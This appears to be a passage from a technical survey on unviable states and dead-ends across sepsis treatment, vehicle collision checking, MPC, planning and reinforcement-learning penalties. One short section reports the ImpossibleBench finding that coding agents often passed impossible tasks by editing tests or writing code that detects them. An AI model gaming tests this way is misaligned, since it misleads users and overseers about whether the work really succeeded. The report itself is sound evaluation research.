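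In one of their two arguments for this, Fatemi and colleagues compare the treatment given with the one the network ranks fifth-best of the 25, and find a considerable gap around the time of the first flag. Part of that gap may be noise, because some gap would appear even if all the treatments were equally good. If the estimates differed only through independent, normally distributed errors, the fifth-highest of 25 would on average lie about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.

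Fatemi and colleagues also make an argument from timing. They examined 151 patients whose records covered at least 24 hours before their first flag and 16 hours after it. The flag could be red or yellow, with yellow being a more sensitive warning that used thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. Before the flag, survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. Four to eight hours before the flag, the estimates turned downwards and doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply. They take the earlier similarity as evidence against an inherent difference between the groups, and suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the dead-ends.

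The order of events is hard to establish because each four-hour step averages the measurements within it. Doctors also give more fluids and vasopressors when a patient's blood pressure falls, so the deterioration may have caused the rise in doses. Two groups with the same average scores can differ in something the scores don't measure, such as how well the infection responds to antibiotics.

Of the 151 patients, 77 survived after a first flag, or about half. The first flag was therefore a poor sign of a dead-end, but it could be a useful alarm, because an alarm is most valuable while the patient can still be saved.

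### Earlier warnings

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give earlier warnings. Their method, DistDeD, estimates the distribution of outcomes for each treatment instead of only the average, and rates the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, called the conditional value at risk. With α = 0.1, this is the average over the worst 10% of outcomes.

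The test of DistDeD used one-hour steps and data on 6,188 patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died, from a newer version of the same database. DistDeD gave its first warning about ten hours earlier on average than the original method, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.66 to 0.79. This area is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen non-survivor as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

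The improvement in ranking is substantial, but it probably doesn't come from the focus on bad outcomes. In this problem a run is worth −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of death, the exact conditional value at risk is

CVaR = −min(1, p/α)

With α = 0.1, a 5% risk of death gives a value of −0.5, and every risk of 10% or more gives −1. These values are only a rescaled version of p, so they can't rank patients better than p does. A patient with a 10% risk also gets the value that only dead-ends have in the original theory.

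The gain must therefore come from better estimates, and the experiments fit this explanation. DistDeD also penalises optimistic estimates for treatments absent from the records. Adding only this penalty to the original method raised the area to 0.77, as did learning distributions without the penalty. Combining the two raised it to 0.79.

The earlier warnings are also ambiguous. DistDeD flagged survivors earlier too, by a similar margin. In Life-Gate, a navigation task where the location of the dead-ends is known, it raised the alarm three steps earlier on average. This warning is useful, but it came before the agent had entered the dead-end region. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments and describe the method as an early-warning system, which is a more accurate description of what both methods have achieved in medicine.

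### How a collision checker works

For vehicles, the laws of motion provide information that hospital records lack. A collision checker can start from the vehicle's position and speed, simulate possible escape manoeuvres, and classify a collision as inevitable if they all fail.

Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, designed a program that checks whether a vehicle among moving objects can still avoid a collision. There are infinitely many possible escape manoeuvres, so the program tests a small selection. Some brake to a stop at a fixed steering angle. Others, called imitating manoeuvres, bring the vehicle to the same speed and direction as one of the moving objects. While the two move identically, they can't collide, just as a stopped car can't hit a wall.

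For each manoeuvre, the program finds all starting positions from which the vehicle would hit any of the objects. It then keeps only the positions that lead to a collision under every manoeuvre. The vehicle may hit different objects under different manoeuvres, such as a wall when it brakes and a lorry when it swerves.

Parthasarathi and Fraichard warn that if the manoeuvres are poorly chosen, their program might classify a collision as inevitable in most states, even where an escape exists. They assume that objects move in straight lines at constant speed and that the vehicle can match the objects' motion. They demonstrated a software prototype on two example scenes and left tests on a real vehicle for later.

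How far the program must look ahead depends on the other traffic. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works out the case of an object coming straight towards a vehicle that cannot swerve. To escape, the vehicle has to stop and then reverse at least as fast as the object approaches. If v is the vehicle's speed, w the object's speed and a the vehicle's maximum acceleration in either direction, it needs a distance of

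(v + w)²/(2a)

A car that can stop from 20 m/s in 25 m needs about 56 m to avoid an object coming towards it at 10 m/s. If the object is 50 m away, full braking would stop the car after 2.5 seconds, exactly when the object hits it. A checker that covered only the next two seconds would miss this collision.

### Ten motorcycle crashes

A collision checker can trigger an automatic brake. Early emergency brakes for cars were meant to act only once a collision was inevitable, because of concerns about liability. Many motorcyclists have another reason to want this restriction, because they dislike systems that interfere with their riding.

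Savino, Giovannini and colleagues (2016), in *Inevitable Collision States for Motorcycle-to-Car Collision Scenarios*, developed a checker to recognise such states. It accounts for braking, swerving and combinations of the two. It classes a collision as inevitable only if neither the rider nor the car's driver can prevent it. A worst-case analysis, which assumes the driver may act to cause the collision, would class collisions as inevitable sooner.

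To select the manoeuvres, they compared sets of different sizes on 27 sample situations and chose one that made the region of inevitable collision as small as possible. They then assumed that further manoeuvres would not shrink it. A limited set of manoeuvres makes the region too large, but they also gave both vehicles optimistic abilities, which make it too small. Optimistic abilities also reduce false alarms, in which the motorcycle brakes when the rider could still have escaped.

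In simulations of ten real junction crashes in which the rider had not braked, the checker gave at most 0.33 seconds' warning before impact. In two of the crashes, the checker recognised the collision only at about the moment it happened. The automatic brake slowed the motorcycle at about 3 m/s², which reduced the impact speed by at most 0.85 m/s, or about 3 km/h. In three cases the reduction was negligible.

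The warnings are so short because a narrow vehicle can often swerve clear. At a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², it takes half a second to move 1 m to the side, whatever the forward speed. At 20 m/s, the motorcycle travels only 10 m in that time, while braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 25 m. If the motorcycle is heading for the edge of the car, it has to move sideways even less, and the collision becomes inevitable only just before impact.

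Savino and colleagues also turned each crash into two near misses, one by shifting the vehicles' starting positions and one by making the rider swerve at the last second. The checker raised no false alarms in the ten shifted cases, but in two of the ten swerving cases it declared a collision inevitable although the motorcycle escaped. The checker assumes that the motorcycle is upright and travelling straight, which was no longer true when the two errors occurred, about half a second after the swerve began. Savino and colleagues propose preventing such errors by checking whether the rider has started to move sideways.

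Near misses are a more informative test of inevitability than crashes. In the crash simulations, nobody attempted the escapes that the checker had ruled out, so the crashes would have happened whether or not its verdict was right. A near miss can show that the verdict was wrong, as happened in two cases.

### The last guaranteed escape

A self-driving car that waits until a collision is inevitable has almost no time to act, so it is more useful to compute states from which an escape is guaranteed. Pek and Althoff do this in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. They start from a state that is certain to be safe, such as standing still behind a stopped vehicle, and work backwards to states from which the car can reach it without a collision. They use known formulas for braking and lane-change distances to keep the computation fast.

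The time-to-react is the longest time for which a car can continue on its present course and still have a guaranteed escape. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a wall, and its designers can guarantee a deceleration of only 6 m/s². It needs 33 m to stop, so the time-to-react is about 1.3 seconds. If the brakes can actually achieve 8 m/s², the driver can wait about 1.75 seconds before braking. Between 1.3 and 1.75 seconds, the car can still stop, but its designers can no longer guarantee that it will.

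The guarantee also depends on how other drivers behave. Pek and Althoff allow for any motion that fits a list of assumptions based partly on traffic rules, for example that nobody drives backwards in a lane. If another driver breaks the rules, a collision may still happen.

A good safety record does not prove that a machine recognises dangerous states. Fraichard reviewed robots that had guided visitors through museums and exhibitions for long periods without noticeable collisions, although none of their collision-avoidance methods could guarantee safety among moving people. He conjectures that collisions were rare because visitors got out of the robots' way.

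### Falls and spills

For a humanoid robot, the usual measures of success are how long before the fall an alarm comes and how often the robot stays up after one. A simple model shows why these conflict. It treats the robot as a mass that moves at a constant height h above the ground. If x is the mass's horizontal position, v its speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the robot can come to rest without a step only if the point

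x + v√(h/g)

lies above its feet. With h = 0.8 m, once this point has passed the toes, its distance from them doubles at least every 0.2 seconds. It takes about a second to grow from 1 cm to 32 cm. If a detector ignores distances below 8 cm so that small sensor errors do not set it off, it loses about 0.6 seconds of that second, time in which the robot could prepare to fall less harmfully.

Even then, the fall is inevitable only if the robot can't save itself with a step. A detector trained on recorded falls has a related weakness, because it learns to predict falls under the robot's current controller, and a better controller might recover from the same states. Its predictions are useful as long as the robot keeps that controller, but they don't identify unviable states.

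It is hard to write down a suitable state for failures such as a spilled drink. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore train a network to predict from camera images how a scene will develop, and compute the safety value within the network's representation of the scene. They classify a state as unviable if the robot finds no escape in the predicted futures, so the classification can only be as reliable as the predictions.

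### Language models and impossible tasks

When a language model writes a text, the state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of one. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, use the dead-end value function to steer models away from words likely to lead to a toxic text. Strict dead-ends are probably rare here, because a writer can usually finish a sentence harmlessly. The method therefore mainly reduces risk and seldom identifies a strict dead-end.

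Testers can deliberately give coding agents impossible tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, changes the automatic tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that passes the tests must have violated the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that detects them. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, often did this.

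The result shows how agents behave when they can't succeed honestly, but not whether they realise that they can't. An agent may have noticed the contradiction and cheated, or it may have decided that the tests were the better guide to what the user wanted. An impossible task is a dead end only in the planning sense, because the agent can't reach the goal but can still stop and report the problem. Stopping is a failure only if the designers count it as one.

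The design's great advantage over the other studies is that the testers made the task impossible, so nobody has to infer that it is impossible from the agents' failures.

### Why a failure proves so little

The false-positive rates in the sepsis study, including the rate of 0.1%, count only flagged patients who survived. But a patient's death does not prove that every untried treatment would also have failed. Suppose that a treatment nobody gave could have saved ten of the 26 non-survivors whose states the method flagged 24 hours before the end. Those ten flags would be wrong, yet every number in the study would be the same.

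Luck also makes such states harder to recognise, since a death doesn't even show that the treatment was a bad choice. *medR* (2026) points out that a very ill patient in intensive care may die despite the best treatment, and a robust one may survive poor treatment.

More records of the same kind would not help much, because doctors who follow the same guidelines tend to treat similar patients alike, so their records reveal little about other policies. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluated a new way of dosing a sedative by giving more weight to patients whose actual doses resembled it. The records of 2,531 patients carried only as much information about the new policy as three patients would have. Calling a state a dead-end makes a claim about every possible policy, including many that resemble nothing in the records.

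A randomised trial could provide better evidence. If doctors gave a different treatment to a randomly chosen half of the flagged patients, and clearly more of them survived than of the rest, some of the flagged patients can't have been in dead-ends. If survival did not improve, that would be evidence against only that treatment.

In a simulator, researchers can return to a flagged state as often as they like and search for a way to avoid failure. Savino and colleagues' near misses are a small version of such a search. Finding a way out disproves the verdict that failure is unavoidable, at least for the simulated system. A long search that finds none makes the verdict more plausible but does not prove it.

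## What do the usual objectives tell an agent that is already in an unviable state?

The car that is 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s will crash whatever its driver does, but it hits the wall at 4 m/s with full braking and at 20 m/s with none. Almost anyone would prefer the slower crash, yet several common controller objectives rank the two as equal.

### Objectives that end in a tie

Under a hard constraint, the controller picks the best policy, for example the fastest, from those that never fail. From 24 m no such policy exists, so the problem has no solution.

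If the objective is the probability of never failing, every policy scores zero, including one that accelerates into the wall.

An infinite penalty for failure gives every policy from an unviable state a total of minus infinity, so the objective cannot rank them. The same problem arises when failure is possible but not certain. The damaged drone over land has a 10% risk of crashing if it lands at once and a slightly higher risk if it hovers first. Both options have an infinite expected loss, so the objective does not favour the safer one.

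### When a controller finds no plan

In model-predictive control (MPC), a tie of this kind can stop the controller from working. At every step, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, subject to constraints, carries out the plan's first action, and then plans again. If no plan meets the constraints, the controller has no action to carry out. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that the system then needs an auxiliary controller, and lists disturbances, model errors and state-estimation errors as causes of this situation. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) says that in this situation "classic MPC theory does not tell us what to do".

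A controller can run out of admissible plans after the state has become unviable, or while it is still viable. The car at 24 m crashes even if it brakes fully from the start, but a controller that plans one second ahead runs out of plans only one second before that crash. Many controllers require each plan to end in a set of states known to be safe. If that set is smaller than the viability kernel, the controller may find no plan in a viable state.

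The usual remedy is to soften the constraints. The controller may then violate them, but each unit of violation adds a penalty to the objective it minimizes, so there is always some plan to carry out. The penalty is called exact if it is large enough that softening changes nothing whenever the constraints can be met. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives a condition for this. Roughly, the penalty per unit of violation must exceed the amount by which loosening the constraint by one unit would reduce the rest of the objective. If driving 1 m into a forbidden zone saves fuel worth 3, any penalty above 3 per metre keeps the vehicle out.

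When the constraints can't be met, however, the original problem has no solution for the softened problem to reproduce, so the form of the penalty and its weights determine what the controller does. *BP-MPC* (2023) penalises both the sum of the violations and the sum of their squares, while *Artificial-reference tracking MPC* gives each state variable its own weight. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of 10 per unit of excess temperature and 1,000 per unit of excess pressure, having checked only that both are high enough to be exact. The ratio makes no difference while the constraints can be met. When they can't, the controller will allow up to 100 units of excess temperature to avoid one unit of excess pressure, whether or not the engineer intended this.

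Softening a constraint does not make the system safe either. Some controllers relax the requirement on the final state so that it might be met again later, but *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control* points out that this can eventually violate the other constraints.

### Planning when the goal may be out of reach

The standard problem in planning is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. In a dead-end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached, costs accumulate forever, so every policy has an infinite expected cost. The same is true of any state from which no policy is certain to avoid dead-ends. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death.

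They propose two ways to compare policies in such problems. One is to put a finite price D on missing the goal. Simply charging D on arrival at a dead-end has an odd consequence. Suppose a state has only one action, which costs ε(D+1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead-end. Its expected cost is

ε(D+1) + (1−ε)D = D + ε

This state still offers a chance of success, but it is rated worse than a dead-end, however large D is. Kolobov and his co-authors therefore let the agent give up in any state by taking a penalty of D, so that no state can have a cost above D. In a dead-end, where each further step adds to the cost and achieves nothing, the best choice is to give up at once.

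That settles what to do only if the agent can end the process for a fixed loss. Somebody with a ticket for a concert in another city, another of their examples, can decide not to go and lose only the price of the ticket, but the pilot of the plane in the cave has no such option.

The other proposal, for cases like Everest, ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. The cost is an average over the runs that succeed. In a dead-end, every policy has zero probability of reaching the goal, so there are no successful runs to average. Kolobov and colleagues define the cost there as zero, which makes all policies equal, and their algorithm returns a policy only for states that are not dead-ends. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also identifies dead-ends as the states whose highest achievable probability of reaching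 the goal is zero.

The two proposals agree outside dead-ends if the dead-end penalty D is large enough. Suppose one action costs 3 and is certain to reach the goal, while another costs 1 and has an even chance of ending in a dead-end. Their expected costs are 3 and 1 + D/2. These are equal when D = 4, so an optimal policy may reach the goal every time or only half the time. With any higher D, only the certain action is optimal. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold, but they know of no principled way to find it in advance. In their experiments on two sets of planning problems, a guess of D = 500 worked every time, and solving the version with a finite penalty was at least ten times faster.

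Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (2012) proposes the same ranking and explains why it leaves out the cost of failed runs. In one example, an agent chooses between an action with a cost of 1 and a 95% chance of reaching the goal, and an action with a cost of −1 and a 5% chance. Being in the dead-end adds no cost. The expected cost is 1.1 for the first action and −0.9 for the second, so an agent that minimises expected cost chooses the second and usually fails. Discounting later costs keeps the totals finite but doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a grid world where doors could close permanently behind or in front of the agent, planners that used discounted costs chose a route with a lower chance of success because its dead-ends had lower costs.

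Teichteil-Königsbuch's criterion doesn't count how bad a failure is, even when the agent can still choose which failures to risk. In a second version of the grid world, two routes had the same chance of success. The criterion chose the one that cost less when it succeeded, although a failure on that route added 3 to the cost of every later move, compared with 1 on the other.

*Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (Kirk, 2026) ranks strategies similarly, but with a finer measure of survival. It compares the probability of surviving the first step, then the first two steps, and so on. It compares rewards, averaged over the runs that never fail, only if all these probabilities are equal. In an unviable state, the reward part is minus infinity for every strategy, but the survival part can still separate them, though in a strange order. For example,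 a strategy that is certain to survive the first step and fail at the second ranks above one that has a 1% chance of failing at the first step and otherwise lasts a hundred steps.

Kirk also claims that if no strategy is certain to avoid failure, failure has probability 1 whatever the rewards are. The drone over land is again a counterexample. The claim does hold if every strategy fails with probability 1. Changing the rewards can then affect only when and how the agent fails.

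### How large must a penalty be?

Reinforcement learning methods usually subtract a finite penalty from the reward when the agent fails. The agent maximises its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. The value of a state is the highest total the agent can achieve from there. Massiani and colleagues examine when the penalty is enough to keep the agent safe. They call a value function safe if every policy that achieves it avoids failure from all viable states and is the best of the policies that do so.

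Their main theorem applies to deterministic systems in which failure is final. It assumes that there is some number of steps T within which the agent fails from every unviable state, whatever it does. There is then a finite penalty p\* such that any larger penalty gives a safe value function. For time in steps, a sufficient penalty is

p\* = [ R(1−γ^(T+1))/(1−γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

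Here R is the highest reward in any unviable state. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leads out of the viability kernel or is taken outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the system inside. V_min is the lowest value of any viable state when the agent must stay safe.

The formula compares the highest return from leaving the kernel with the lowest return from staying. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the worst viable state has a value of 0. An agent that leaves can gain at most 1 immediately and at most 1 at each later step, up to and including the failure. The penalty must outweigh all of these rewards, even though it is discounted over the up to T steps between leaving and failure. Dividing by γ^T compensates for that discounting.

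| Discount factor | Longest time to failure | Weight left when the penalty falls due | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | about 23 |
| 0.9 | 50 steps | 0.5% | about 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 61% | about 68 |

Even when rewards are at most 1, a penalty of 100 may therefore be too small for an agent that discounts heavily and can postpone failure for a long time.

A smaller penalty than the formula's may be enough, depending on the rewards. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that can crash or drift out of radio range. If the satellite received a reward only for resting at its target height, any positive penalty was enough, because no unviable state could lead to the reward. If it received a reward of 1 whenever it was near that height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be about 111, because the satellite could collect rewards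 as it passed the target on its way to failure.

A discount factor closer to 1 usually reduces the penalty needed, but not always. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, which takes five seconds from the edge. If it falls off the edge, it gains 1 during the one-second fall and then breaks. With very heavy discounting, the penalty must be large because the impact comes only at the end of the fall. With less discounting, the required penalty first falls, then rises again towards 6, which is the 5 lost by crossing the shelf plus the 1 gained by falling.

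*Viability of Future Actions* points out that a penalty above the threshold is exact in the same sense as in MPC. If the agent is also rewarded for entropy, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, though a large enough one can come as close as desired.

### Delaying failure or hastening it

The theorem applies to agents that start in a viable state. A disturbance or an error in the agent's model can still put it outside the kernel. The penalty can no longer prevent failure there, but it still affects when the agent fails.

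Suppose the agent receives the same reward r at every step before it fails, and fails after k steps at a penalty of p. Its total is

r(1−γ^k)/(1−γ) − pγ^k = r/(1−γ) − γ^k [ p + r/(1−γ) ]

Only γ^k depends on when the agent fails, and it shrinks as k grows. If p + r/(1−γ) is positive, a later failure gives a higher total, so the agent delays failure as long as it can. If the sum is negative, the agent fails as soon as it can. If the sum is zero, the agent is indifferent to when it fails.

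The term r/(1−γ) is what the agent would receive if it went on for ever. With r = −1 and γ = 0.9 this is −10, so the switch is at p = 10. With a penalty of 50, failing after one step gives −46 and failing after 20 steps about −14.9, so the agent delays. With a penalty of 5, the totals are −5.5 and about −9.4, so it fails at once. (The sums of Massiani and colleagues also count a reward at the moment of failure, which would put the switch at 9.)

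In the car at 24 m, an agent with the larger penalty brakes as hard as it can, and one with the smaller penalty accelerates. Braking also makes the crash gentler, but that isn't why the agent brakes, because its penalty is the same at any speed.

If the reward is also r in viable states, staying safe forever gives r/(1−γ). The agent then prefers safety under the same condition that makes it prefer to delay failure, so any penalty large enough to keep it in the kernel also makes it postpone failure once it is outside.

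This is no longer true if the rewards differ. Massiani and colleagues classify negative rewards outside the kernel as benign, because they make leaving less attractive and so never raise the penalty needed. But these rewards can also make an agent that has already left fail sooner. Suppose a designer gives the car's agent 0 per step while it can still stop, −1 per step once it can't, and a penalty of 5 for the crash. With γ = 0.9, the agent will always brake in time if it can. But if a patch of oil carries it past the last point where it could have stopped, it will accelerate into the wall to end the negative rewards.

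Moving the penalty earlier raises a similar problem. Massiani and colleagues suggest that if one unviable state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first, because discounting then weakens the penalty less. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent can collect at most 10 in total after leaving the kernel, so a penalty of about 11 at the boundary would be enough, compared with about 2,150 for a failure 50 steps later. But the designer would have to know where the boundary is. And once the agent has crossed it, the penalty has already been applied and no longer affects the agent's choices. If all later rewards are zero, every policy is again equally good.

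### When failure can be postponed without limit

The theorem needs a single time limit T that holds for all unviable states. A finite deterministic system always has one, because the trimming procedure ends after finitely many rounds.

In continuous systems there may be no limit. Consider a number x that changes at the rate

dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

and suppose that the system fails when |x| reaches 10. The further x is from zero, the faster it moves away, and the controller can push back with a strength of at most 1. At x = 1 a full push of −1 just holds the system still, and below 1 it drives x back. The viability kernel is therefore the interval from −1 to 1.

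From x = 1 + ε, the best the controller can do is to keep pushing with −1. The distance from 1 then grows as εe^t and reaches 9, where the system fails, after

ln(9/ε)

Failure comes after about 4.5 seconds if ε is 0.1, and after about 16 seconds if ε is a millionth. Every tenfold reduction in ε adds another 2.3 seconds, so no T covers all unviable states.

As a result, there may be no penalty large enough to keep the agent inside the kernel. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per second outside the kernel and nothing inside, the penalty for failure is one million, and the weight of rewards and penalties falls by a factor of e every second. If the agent stays inside, its total is 0. If it crosses the boundary by a millionth and then pushes back as hard as it can, it collects rewards worth almost 1 before it fails. The discounted penalty is about 0.11, so its total is about 0.89. If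 the penalty were larger, the agent could still get a positive total by crossing by a smaller amount.

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption conflicts with a standard one in control theory, that the rate of change varies smoothly enough between neighbouring states. They argue that models built on the standard assumption are useful well inside the kernel but unrealistic at its edge. A common model of walking predicts that a robot in certain states would need infinitely many steps to stop, or to fall. Yet computations for this and similar models suggest that a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps, and observations of people and robots support this. A model of honeybees predicts that a bee slows down so gradually that it never lands, but real bees land because their extended legs touch the surface first.

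The reply is plausible for physical systems, since no real controller can place a robot within a millionth of a boundary and hold it there. But the evidence for it is indirect. The walking result concerns how quickly a walker can stop when a fall is avoidable, and is little evidence of how long one can stay up when it isn't. The honeybees are reaching a target, not avoiding a failure. Massiani and colleagues leave open what conditions would make penalties reliable for the smoother models.

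### Why a penalty cannot set a level of risk

Some tasks allow a little risk, for example a 1% chance of failure in exchange for better performance. Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show that a penalty is a poor way to handle such tasks. An agent can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward of 1 one step later and then ends in failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk may be at most 0.01. If θ is the probability of taking the dangerous action, both the expected reward and the risk are 0.1θ. The best permitted choice is therefore θ = 0.1, where the risk equals the limit.

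With a penalty p for failure, the agent instead maximises

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the best choice is always to take the dangerous action. If p is above 10, the best choice is never to take it. At exactly 10 the expression is zero for every θ, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.1 over any other probability, including 1. (This treats the decision as a single choice. If the agent can choose again at every step, the best permitted probability is about 0.09, but the penalty has the same defect.)

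A limit on risk often calls for an agent that sometimes takes the dangerous action and sometimes doesn't. An agent that maximises a single total will mix two actions only when both are equally good, and then any mixture is equally good. This difficulty disappears when the permitted risk is zero, because the agent can rule out the critical actions. It can't do so when noise leaves no state from which failure is certain to be avoidable, as in the room with Gaussian noise. Massiani and colleagues suggest limiting the risk directly in such cases, and expect penalising failure to lead to worse policies.

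## What should be minimised when the violation can be ended?

Every policy from an unviable state leads to a violation, but when the violation can be ended, only some policies end it. For example, a car that enters a bend too fast will leave its lane whatever its driver does, but the driver can steer back. Similarly, an overheated server room can cool down, and an overfished stock can recover.

Unviable states therefore fall into two groups. From states in the first group, the system can pass through the failure set and reach the viability kernel, where it can stay safe forever. From states in the second, it will keep breaking the limit, either continuously or repeatedly. In both groups, the agent may still influence how large the violations are and how long they last.

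### Four measures that disagree

Let the violation at any moment be the amount by which the system exceeds its limit, or zero if it is within the limit. An agent could minimise the largest violation, the discounted sum of all violations, the total time spent in violation, or the time until the system returns to the kernel.

Luc Doyen and Patrick Saint-Pierre studied the total time in 1997. Their minimal time of crisis is the shortest time that the system must spend in the failure set F:

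C(x) = inf over controls of the total time for which x(t) ∈ F

In discrete time, C is zero for viable states, finite for other states from which the system can reach the kernel, and infinite for the rest.

The table compares three plans for a server room, with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour.

| Plan | Largest violation | Discounted sum | Hours in violation | Hours until safe for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
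| 5° too warm for one hour, then safe | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4° too warm for ever | 4 | 40 | infinite | never |
| Safe for ten hours, 5° too warm for two, then safe | 5 | 3.3 | 2 | 12 |

The permanent violation is the best plan when plans are judged by their largest violation, and the worst by every other measure. The delayed violation has the lowest sum only because of the discount. Without the discount, its sum would be 10, compared with 5 for the single hour.

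The right measure depends on how the violation does harm. If a pipe bursts above a certain pressure, the peak matters most. If heat wears out a machine gradually, the sum of the violation over time is a better guide. Time in violation ignores severity, so it rates one hour at 20° too warm as better than two hours at 1° too warm. Time to return has to be measured until the system reaches the kernel, not just until the violation ends, because a car that swings back into its lane too steeply will leave it again on the other side.

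### How the maximum can hide a permanent violation

Suppose a fish stock is 60,000 tonnes and the legal minimum is 100,000. The stock grows by 10% a year, less the catch. If the fishery closes, the stock is back above the minimum after six years. With a catch of 5,000 tonnes a year, recovery takes 17 years. With a catch of 6,000 tonnes a year, the stock stays at 60,000 indefinitely.

The largest shortfall is 40,000 tonnes under all three policies, because the maximum includes the present shortfall. An agent that minimises only the largest violation will avoid making the shortfall worse, but it has no reason to let the stock recover. The discounted sum of the shortfalls does distinguish the policies. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, it is about 117,000 tonnes for closure, 260,000 for the 5,000-tonne catch and 400,000 for the 6,000-tonne catch.

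### One objective for viable states and another for the rest

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning call viable states feasible and unviable ones infeasible, and several of their methods give the agent a different objective in each group. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) have the agent maximise reward from viable starting states, on condition that it never breaks the limit. From unviable ones, the agent ignores reward and minimises the largest violation. They consider optimising reward there meaningless, since a violation will happen anyway.

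Ignoring reward in unviable states is a strict rule when a violation can be ended. In the fishery, a catch of 1,000 tonnes a year would delay recovery by only one year, from six to seven. An agent that follows the rule cannot make this trade, however much the catch is worth to the people who depend on it.

The agent doesn't know at first which states are viable, so Yu and colleagues use one formula for all of them. In each state s, it minimises

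−V(s) + λ(s) · V_h(s)

where V is the expected total reward and V_h the largest value of the constraint function from now on, which is positive if there is a violation. This is the safety value with its sign reversed. The weight λ(s) rises as long as V_h(s) is positive. In an unviable state it would rise without limit, so they cap it at a large number, and prove that the solution approaches that of the two-part objective as the cap grows.

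With any finite cap, however, the agent chooses between policies with equal V_h by their reward. In the fishery, V_h is the same whether the agent closes the fishery or catches 6,000 tonnes a year. A tonne of fish left in the sea grows to 1.1 tonnes by next year, but at a discount factor of 0.9 that is worth only 0.99 tonnes now. The agent will therefore keep catching 6,000 tonnes a year and never let the stock recover.

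Yu and colleagues first tested the method on a point that can accelerate at no more than 0.5 and must keep its position and speed between −5 and 5. At speed v, it needs a distance of v² to stop, so from position 0 it is viable at a speed of 2 but not at 3. The learned set closely matched the one computed numerically from the known dynamics.

In a second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted range of heights. Over five training runs, the method learned to follow the circle closely inside the range without violations. A method based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach danger, also avoided violations but only flew horizontally. Two other methods, one using a fixed penalty and the other limiting the expected total violation, earned more reward but broke the height limit.

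The third set of tests used Safety Gym, in which simulated robots with up to 112 sensor readings must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The method kept to the constraints better than its competitors and earned comparable or higher rewards. These results mainly support the half of the objective that applies to viable states, because they cover average reward and the rate of violations but don't show separately how the agent behaved after entering an unviable state.

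### A guarantee of return

Ganai and colleagues criticise minimising the largest violation because it doesn't ensure that an agent returns to safety when it can, and because the agent can accumulate any number of smaller violations. It also makes learning harder. If the agent reduces a smaller violation, the largest one stays the same, so the agent gets no sign that it has improved.

Their method, RESPO, minimises the discounted sum instead. For deterministic systems, they prove that if some policy can get back to the kernel, the best policy under their objective also does, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

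A simple case shows why this condition is needed. A permanent violation of 1 per step costs

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. If the way out requires a single violation of 3, the agent takes it in the second case but not in the first. The switch is at γ = 2/3.

A longer way out needs a higher discount factor. If the agent has to endure a violation of 3 for k steps before it is safe, leaving costs 3(1−γ^k)/(1−γ), so it leaves only if

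γ^k > 2/3

If the way out takes ten steps, the agent leaves only when γ is above about 0.960. If it takes a hundred steps, γ must be above about 0.996. At the common value of 0.99, the agent leaves if the way out takes at most 40 steps, and otherwise stays in violation for ever.

Breaks between violations have a similar effect. If an agent that stays outside the kernel incurs a violation of 1 immediately and then every 20 steps, its total discounted violation is about 1.1 at γ = 0.9 and 5.5 at γ = 0.99. An exit with a total violation of 3 is then worthwhile only at the higher value of γ. The proof assumes that breaks have a maximum length. This is always true in a finite deterministic model, but may not be in a continuous system.

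But the guarantee places no limit on the largest violation. With γ = 0.999, a room that is permanently 0.1° too warm has a discounted total violation of 100, so the agent would accept an hour at 99° too warm if that ended the violation. If such an hour would destroy the equipment, the designer also needs to limit the largest violation.

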